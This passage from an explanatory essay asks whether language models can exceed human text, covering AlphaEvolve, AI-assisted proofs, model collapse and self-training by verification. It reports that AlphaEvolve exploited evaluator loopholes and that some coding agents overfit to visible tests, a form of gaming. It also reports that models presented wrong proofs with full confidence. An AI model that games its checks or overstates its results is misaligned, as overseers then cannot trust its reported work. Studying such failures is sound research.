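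Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) also credits the language-model system, but mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) builds on AlphaEvolve's method by removing the need for complex numbers, and the 2026 version reduces rounding errors. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 as the fewest multiplications known to be enough, except in a special arithmetic with only two numbers, where 47 are enough.

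A search loop is only as good as its evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited loopholes in evaluators. For instance, an evaluator that tests whether a curve is positive by checking a limited number of points may accept one that dips below zero between them.

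Expert advice also made a large difference. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to construct the smallest possible set of points with a certain property, and it found much smaller sets once the researchers told it what size was achievable, but not how to reach it. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had taken the time to try, and think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

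A search loop can raise its score without finding a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four similar systems. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On programming contests with hidden tests, two of the four systems overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems.

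### Whether the model or the system goes beyond imitation

A sceptic can accept all these results and reply that only the system as a whole, not the model, has gone beyond human text. On this view, the interpreter does the calculating, the evaluator identifies which attempts succeed, and the model only writes the sort of code that programmers write. Lin and Xu's first proof fits this view, because it establishes the wider range for a model paired with a tool, and the same model still has to guess without it.

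A person with an instrument is in a similar position. In 1610, Galileo used a telescope to discover four moons of Jupiter, which he couldn't have seen without it. The telescope didn't improve his eyesight, but it let astronomers see beyond the limit of the unaided eye. Galileo still had to decide where to point it and work out what the moving dots were.

A result that depends on tools therefore doesn't refute the claim that a base model can't go beyond human text, or the claim that a post-trained model can't do so alone. Refuting those takes separate evidence, such as the chess models or the Manufactoria experiment. But anyone who makes this objection accepts that the third claim about imitation, that a model can't go beyond human text even with tools and checkers, is false. That claim matters most to someone who wants to know what current AI systems can do, since many of them use tools.

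With the same evaluator, a better language model finds better solutions, and researchers can partly measure the model's contribution by changing one part of the system at a time. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues used only a small language model, and also when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its earlier successes. In Georgiev and colleagues' tests, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on an easy problem, and failed to find the most elaborate constructions on a harder one.

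People also deserve some of the credit, because they choose the problem and write the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

A fair comparison with people should let them use computers too. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. So AlphaEvolve can produce something new without exceeding what people with good software could have done. Even so, a new and better solution refutes the claim that a model with tools can only reproduce what people have already written.

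Galileo learned from what he saw and could use that knowledge the next night without looking again, but a search doesn't change the parameters of AlphaEvolve's language models. The system stores its discoveries in a database outside the models. The models can use those discoveries if the software puts them in a prompt, but a developer has to train a model on the discoveries to make them part of its own knowledge.

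## Discoveries made by AI as a test of the argument

Mathematicians and AI companies have used language models to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. These results are evidence against the argument that language models can only reproduce what people have written. How strong the evidence is depends on how new each result is and how much of the work people did.

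### Conditions for a fair test

A discovery tests the argument fairly if it meets four conditions:

1. Nobody had answered the question before.
2. The answer is correct.
3. The central idea does not appear in earlier text.
4. Outsiders know what people contributed.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

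Another way to rule out copying is to keep the answers secret. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never published, and banned human help with the mathematics. In the organisers' own trials, leading models confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Such a test shows whether a model can solve a problem without having read the solution, but it can't show that a model goes beyond people, because the mathematicians already know the answers.

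The best evidence that a proof is correct is a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about, because a proof can pass every check and leave the original question open. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. This is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes.

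OpenAI's September solution of another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, shows how hard it can be to trace ideas and assign credit. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper OpenAI published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a mathematician who studies the paper may be studying a different argument. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. The company denied this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). While that dispute is unresolved, the solution is a poor test of what the model can do by itself.

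### The unit distance conjecture

A result from May 2026 meets the conditions better. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a sheet of paper. In 1946 he conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found a better one, which gains roughly another 1% in pairs over the grid each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, it would have twice as many pairs as the grid after 70 doublings. Erdős's conjecture allowed virtually no such gain.

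OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that it did not train specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The model produced the proof when the company tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine outside mathematicians then checked and shortened the proof.

The proof uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. Its tools have been standard for decades, but the mathematicians involved considered applying them to this problem far-fetched. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Will Sawin of Princeton explained that the natural approach is to pick one richer number system and use larger and larger pieces of it, which only gives Erdős's figure again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. Sawin wrote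 that the reason this works was not obvious to any human.

According to Bloom, to find the proof a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, be willing to try to prove Erdős wrong, want to translate the grid into number theory, and be familiar with a specialised branch of that field. A person could meet each of these conditions, but apparently no one had met them all in 80 years.

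### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each published group. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from a single fixed procedure and took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model mostly received a single prompt. This leaves little room for hints tailored to a particular problem.

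OpenAI did not publish the prompts, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants the company to release the thousands of unsolved problems too. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. If so, the model contributed more than the release suggests.

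Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, while the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a figure of about 45% of papers. The results without a Lean proof are less certain. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites the news site Retraction Watch. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable.

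Specialists disagree about the value of the results. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the release the start of a new era for mathematics. One of the best-known results is a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI departed from its fixed procedure for this result, and people edited the write-up. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to see anyone prove it in his lifetime, but he recognised many of the proof's ideas as ones people had "toyed with" and never put together.

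The errors affect how much to trust an unchecked manuscript by this model. They have little bearing on whether models are limited to human text, since one correct and original proof would be enough to show that models can go beyond it.

### Local smoothing and the exponential time hypothesis

On 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture concerns waves that focus, as light does behind a lens. Such a wave can become extremely concentrated but, according to the conjecture, only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much more spread out. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model's proof covers every dimension.

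The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture. Suppose someone turns a pencil in midair to point in every direction, while sweeping through as little space as possible. The conjecture limits how much space a thinner pencil can save. In 2025, Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in three dimensions. Another mathematician called their proof a once-in-a-century result in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). About a year and a half later, the model extended their result to all higher dimensions.

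OpenAI says the key step is a newly constructed auxiliary equation, which isn't part of the problem but helps to solve it (summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, 2026). This would be good evidence of originality if specialists confirmed that nobody had used such an equation before. Specialists have had trouble making such judgments, and at a meeting in London in late October many criticised AI companies for publishing papers that people can hardly follow.

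Two days before the local smoothing proof, OpenAI's system had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis states, roughly, that any algorithm for finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of values. Computer scientists widely believed this, and hundreds of papers assumed it. A model that reproduced the aggregate of its training text would have repeated this belief. As with the unit distance conjecture, the system corrected an error that experts shared, rather than merely filling a gap in the human record.

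### The Riemann hypothesis and other guided work

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from a known series of exceptions. The positions of these points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given value. OpenAI's result from October, which is weaker than the hypothesis, ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8. An earlier attempt with Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a lesser result as a by-product, which Anthropic described as extending mathematicians' ideas.

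On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, developed with an internal version of Claude. They worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing the direction and Claude proposing and developing arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. For example, one part of the proof applies a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the chain's length, and Alpöge acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics involved.

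The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it within a day. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

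The originality of the ideas is much harder to judge, because Alpöge has not published a readable explanation. Keating thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's weaker result. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. In March, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had said that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He also speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

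Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement but had not finished writing it by then. If the proof is correct, people could have settled the question at about the same time without AI, though that would not make Claude's contribution a copy of public text.

Google DeepMind's December work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture also combined AI with expert guidance. The conjecture, which dates from the 1980s, predicts how often different class groups occur. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove one case, and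 a computer checked the main theorems. The result is evidence of what Pagano and the agents can do together, but it doesn't establish who supplied the decisive ideas.

The RSA factoring records of September 2026 are weaker evidence of originality, although nobody had publicly factored those numbers before. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

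### Whether the proofs only recombine known methods

A defender of the argument can reply that these proofs rearrange methods people had already published. The unit distance proof and OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis fit that description fairly well.

Taken literally, the objection can't be refuted, because every proof in Lean follows rules written by people, so even the most original one recombines something. The objection is testable only if it means that specialists can trace every important concept and construction in the proofs to earlier work. One that they could not trace would refute it, especially if mathematicians went on to use it for other problems. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof may qualify, and so may something in the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

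Many human discoveries would fail this test. Einstein's general theory of relativity describes gravity with the existing mathematics of curved spaces, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him use. In his remark about the Riemann hypothesis, Tao counts a new connection between existing areas as the sort of achievement that makes the problem valuable, and mathematicians don't usually regard finding one as imitation.

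Anyone who makes this objection also gives up most of the original argument. Premise 3 implies that a model can't do better than the people who wrote its training text, and none of them had disproved Erdős's conjecture. If models can recombine everything people have published, their limit is instead whatever follows from that text, as with the earlier two-step questions about films and awards. The small model in that experiment, trained only by imitation, usually failed to combine facts from different writers, but OpenAI's reasoning model combined two fields of mathematics.

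### Whether the results depend on exact checks

Mathematics is unusual in having a nearly perfect way to check answers. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. If so, the discoveries would still be real, but they would be limited evidence of what models can do in medicine, history or politics.

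The errors in these results are good evidence that checking matters. The models in the February challenge presented their eight wrong proofs as confidently as their two right ones, and the sign error in OpenAI's release spread from one manuscript to two others. Without a proof checker or an expert, a reader would have had trouble telling the discoveries from the mistakes.

But Lean did not necessarily guide the discoveries. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had the written disproof of the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October and the Lean version on 17 October, and that the local smoothing proof followed the same pattern a day or two later. In both cases, the model appears to have found the argument before Lean confirmed it. Automatic checks may still have been essential in training, where they can supply the rewards.

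A new hypothesis in biology or physics that came from a model and survived experiments would count against this objection. The test is fair because people have made many such discoveries, but they often had to wait for confirmation. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and Arthur Eddington measured starlight bending near the sun in 1919. A lack of comparable results from AI in 2026 could mean that models are bad at forming hypotheses, or only that experiments take longer than checking a proof in Lean.

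### Whether language models can invent axioms

A more fundamental objection is that proving theorems is the wrong kind of discovery for this test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives consequences from given rules, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't have come up with those assumptions.

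Zahavy's argument starts from physics before Einstein, when Newton's theory of gravity predicted almost everything correctly. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been easier than replacing the theory. Einstein instead imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy believes this step depended on simulating a physical experience. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable.

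The mathematical discoveries do not refute this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is deduction in Zahavy's sense, because it relies on no unproven assumptions beyond the standard foundations of Lean's library, and he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. However, deduction involves more than routine steps. It also requires choosing which objects to construct along the way, and the rules of logic give no guidance on which ones will help.

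Zahavy's own historical account also weakens his claim that language models are structurally incapable of the step. He explains that Einstein began from a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts at a distance, and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields, and he says an AI could plausibly find that conflict in the scientific literature. So the text of the time contained a reason to look for a new theory, even though the planets' positions provided almost none. Physical experience wasn't enough either, since Henri Poincaré had a body and knew the formula for time in what became special relativity, but regarded the time it gave as fictitious. One physicist's reliance on imagined sensations doesn't show that every route to a new principle requires them.

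Some experimental evidence supports Zahavy's view. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival explanations reinterprets the existing theory. It used three historical cases and two invented ones, with 12 attempts at each. In some versions, the researchers disguised all the names and symbols so that the model could not recognise the case. In some of these, they also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

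| | Names shown | Names disguised | Names disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well overall only when it was given the names. Relativity was the exception, because its characteristic formula is recognizable whatever letters it contains. This suggests that the model was mostly recalling history. However, it was much smaller than the systems behind the mathematical discoveries, and choosing between explanations is a different task from inventing one.

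A model that proposed the equivalence of gravity and acceleration without having read about it would directly refute the argument. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text and a way to detect whether later material was mixed in. The model is asked about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and if it knows about events after its cutoff, it has seen later text. But Einstein had the idea in 1907 and published a theory based on it in 1912, so a collection from 1913 could contain the idea even without any later material. The test therefore requires text from before 1907. A model trained on that text might fail simply because too little of it survives to train a capable model.

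It would be better evidence if a current model proposed a new physical principle and later experiments confirmed it, since the principle could not have leaked into its training data. Very few human scientists have passed that test. Hendrik Lorentz had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein but kept the aether in his theory, and no one concludes that he could only repeat what others had written. If Zahavy is right about current models, they fall short of Einstein, but that limit is much higher than the one in the original argument.

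### Which claim about imitation fails

Language models can go beyond human text when they have tools and checkers. The local smoothing proof, the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all answered open questions, and computers have checked all three. Alpöge's guidance affects how the credit should be divided, but he says Claude supplied mathematics that he had not mastered.

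The unit distance result is also strong evidence against the claim about post-trained models working alone. According to OpenAI's description, a general-purpose model wrote the proof without a search system built around it, and mathematicians checked the proof only afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say in that description whether the model could run programs or look things up, so the evidence is not quite conclusive.

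The systems behind these results had post-training as well as next-token training, so the results don't show what a base model can do. Nobody has published how often the base models would find the same proofs, even with a very large number of attempts. The discoveries therefore don't show whether post-training taught these systems something new or made them much better at finding arguments that their base models would almost never produce.

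## Training a model on its own output

What a model discovers during a search isn't stored in its parameters until someone trains a model on it. Premise 5, that a model can't learn from itself what it doesn't already know, fails when something selects the better outputs before training. If a model trains on everything it writes, it can get worse.

### Information and computation

The best support for premise 5 comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose M is a fact about the world, X is data about it, and Y is anything a program computes from X without further access to M. Then:

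I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, processing data can't add information about the world. A model whose training text ends in 2025 can't learn who won a 2026 election by writing a million essays about it and training on them.

But the inequality doesn't account for the work it takes to use information. Writing the factors of 10403 next to it adds no information, because the number determines them, but it saves anyone who needs the factors from having to compute them. A proof likewise adds no information to its axioms. Mathematicians already had the axioms they needed when Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, but it took 35 years to prove it in every dimension. If a model finds such a proof after a long search, a successor trained on it can use the result without repeating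 the search.

An experiment in Hector Zenil's paper *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* shows that more computation can produce better predictions from the same data. The researchers chose 48 hidden rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. Several programs saw the first 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 digits was right 54.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Another program searched a list of candidate rules and averaged the predictions of all those that fitted the 16 digits. It was right 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy rose as the researchers let it search longer rules. However, the researchers supplied the list of candidate rules, which gave the program information beyond the 16 digits.

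### How rare answers disappear

Suppose a model gives some answer a probability of 1%, and its successor trains on 100 of the model's answers. The chance that the 1% answer is missing from those 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, a successor that copies the proportions in its training data will give it a probability of 0, so it can't appear in the next generation's data either. In a real network the probability doesn't reach exactly 0, but it may become so low that the model almost never gives the answer.

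*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the process with a fair die. Ten rolls miss at least one of the six faces 73% of the time, and a die reweighted to match those rolls would never land on any missing face.

An answer that survives can also become more common by luck. Its expected share stays at 1%, but random changes add up over the generations until a single answer has taken over. The 1% answer has a 1% chance of being that answer, whether it is right or wrong, because the process doesn't favour right answers.

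Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this process, model collapse, widely known with a 2024 paper in Nature. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new generation on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues identified two causes: samples are finite, as in the example above, and a model can't represent its training data perfectly, so each generation adds distortions.

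### Keeping the original data

According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding a model's output to the original data, instead of replacing the data with it, can prevent collapse.

To see why, suppose there are 100 original examples, each generation writes 100 more, and every model copies the proportions in its training data exactly. The table measures variety as the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ, given as a percentage of that chance in the original data.

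| Generations | Variety left if new data replace old | Variety left if all data stay | Original examples as a share of all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.4% | 9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.4% | 0.1% |

When each generation's 100 examples replace the previous ones, the data lose an average of 1% of their remaining variety per generation, so the variety halves in about 69 generations. With 10,000 examples per generation, halving takes about 6,900 generations. If all the data stay, each new batch is a smaller part of the total and changes it less. With batches of 100, the average total loss then never reaches 0.7%.

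Fresh human text reverses the drift rather than just slowing it. If a share α of each generation's data is fresh and the models learn perfectly, the difference between the model and human text is multiplied by 1 − α each generation. With 10% fresh text, the difference halves in about seven generations.

Real models don't learn perfectly, and researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, the expected error under pure replacement initially grows at least as fast as the square of the number of generations. It also finds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. But *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment with diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images, in which errors kept building up even with 10% fresh data in every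 round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the sample size.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. If a fixed share of the data is flawed, a model trained on more of it gets closer to the flawed mixture instead of the truth, so its error levels off. This differs from the runaway loss in the table because the error doesn't have to grow with each generation.

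### Agents that narrow their own conversation

A model's output can lose variety even without retraining. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds, with no topic, task or outside information. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then used software to measure how much different ten-round stretches varied in meaning.

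The agents kept using new words, but their conversations hardly moved to new subjects. On a scale where 0 means identical, the second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from its first ten rounds. Separate conversations by the same model also stayed on similar subjects. Reddit discussions among people, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of subjects.

The researchers tried 13 remedies in shorter runs, including different prompts, more agents, mixing models from different companies and inserting random outside text every 30 rounds. None reliably helped. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, by 36, but the distance its conversations travelled fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning that rewarded variety made separate conversations differ more, but only because each ended up repeating its own nonsense.

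A model talking only to itself also levelled off, so the agents' tendency to agree with each other can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model tends to copy patterns from earlier in the conversation, and that each copy makes the next one more likely. In Llama 3, an open model, they found components that do this copying, which became somewhat more active as the conversation went on.

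If developers trained a model on such conversations, the data would already have lost variety before training began. But these agents had no goal and no way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Kong and colleagues note that they measured variety and did not test whether such systems can produce new knowledge.

### How selection changes the training data

Suppose a model answers each question correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 240 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so 77% of the 310 accepted answers are right. A successor that imitates the accepted answers perfectly will be right 77% of the time, even though the original model wrote all of its training data.

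A verifier that does no better than chance accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. If 300 of 1,000 answers are right and the verifier accepts half of each kind, 150 right and 350 wrong answers remain, so the data are still 30% right. A verifier that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones makes the data worse.

The gain also depends on the model's answers varying between attempts. If the model always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong, filtering only removes hard questions from the data. The accepted answers are still 77% right, but the successor learns nothing new from them and stays at 30% on the full set.

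Whether repeating the process helps depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. The table compares a verifier that makes independent mistakes from round to round with one that misjudges the same answers every time.

| Rounds of filtering and training | Right answers, independent mistakes | Right answers, same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 96% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 77% |

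When the mistakes repeat, the successor writes only answers that the verifier accepts, so a second round changes nothing. The 23% of its answers that are still wrong contain errors that this verifier can't detect.

The arithmetic is the same whether the verifier is a program, a person or the model itself. Running code or doing an experiment can provide information the model lacked. If the model judges its own answers, the data-processing inequality implies that its judgments can't add information, so any improvement has to come from better use of what the model already contains.

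### When a model is its own verifier

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve by training on its own output. A model can easily calculate the probability it gives to an answer, but finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Self-training can partly reduce this difficulty.

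In the earlier example about favourite cities, a model that picks the likeliest word at each step answers New York, which has a probability of 30%, even though Paris has 45%. If the model instead samples ten complete answers and keeps the one it gives the highest probability, it picks Paris more than 99% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the answers it keeps then teaches it to say Paris immediately.

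Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. The score can be the answer's probability, as here, or the model's own grade. They tested the method on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers per question and choosing the most probable. This often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers kept some of the improvement.

Fine-tuning on selected samples provably works only if the base model already gives good answers enough probability to turn up in a feasible number of samples. A reinforcement learning version can in theory avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

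Sharpening also works only if the answers a model scores highly tend to be right. If the model scores a common misconception highly, sharpening will make it repeat the misconception more consistently, as happens with voting at low temperature.

### Measuring the generation–verification gap

How much can real models gain from checking themselves? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap:

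gap = average score after filtering − average score before filtering

In the filtering example, the gap is 77 − 30 = 47 percentage points. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in several open families, then had the models judge the answers. On school mathematics and competition problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under almost every judging method, even though they answered some questions correctly. Two of these models had 0.5 billion parameters, but Llama 2, with 7 billion, had the same problem.

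Larger models did better, particularly when they explained their judgment and gave a score from 1 to 10. With this method, filtering achieved a steadily larger share of the possible improvement as the computing power used to train the model increased. Asking a model only to label an answer correct or incorrect was less reliable, and even some medium-sized models gained nothing from it.

Increasing model size did not help on every task. Most models gained nothing on questions that required retrieving information, or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. When one model judged another's answers, the gap increased with the judge's ability and decreased with the ability of the model that wrote the answers.

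Repeated rounds stopped helping after a handful, by which point the gap had fallen to zero and the answers had become less varied. The rate at which the gap fell did not depend on the model's size. This resembles the filtering example in which the verifier repeats its mistakes. Combining several ways of judging answers helped, since the methods differed somewhat in which answers passed.

Song and colleagues warn that a score can rise after self-training for trivial reasons, such as the model learning a test's answer format, so they measure the gap before updating the model. A positive gap shows that the model's judgments contain useful information, but training may not transfer all of it to the updated model.

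### Checking facts

Facts differ from mathematics because reasoning cannrecover a fact the model never learned. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this with 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They trained eight open models on ten wordings of each fact, then asked the models to supply the answer and, separately, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

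The models learned to recognise right answers before they could produce them. With more training, both abilities usually reached a high level and the gap closed, though one small model kept a gap throughout. Further training on unrelated facts soon removed much of the models' ability to produce the answers, but they remained better at recognising them.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. The questions covered share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. When a fact had too little coverage, the models could neither produce nor check an answer. With more coverage, they could check an answer but not produce one, and with enough, they could do both.

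Self-training on facts can therefore help only in a narrow range of cases. A model may recognise the right answer when shown it, but filtering can only keep answers the model has written itself. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, fewer than 1% of the answers accepted by the verifier in the earlier example will be right. This may help explain why Song and colleagues found so little improvement in information retrieval.

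Facts that change cause another problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models started giving the new answer but rated both answers as correct. Nothing in the new text indicated that the old answer was wrong. Such a model rarely writes the outdated answer but would accept it when filtering text from other sources.

### Training on checked solutions

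People can supply the verdicts without writing the solutions. Eric Zelikman and colleagues did this in 2022 with STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which repeats the following steps:

1. A model writes step-by-step reasoning and an answer for each question in a collection.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the known correct answer.
3. For questions the model got wrong, the program shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there.
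4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and on school mathematics.

| | Everyday knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
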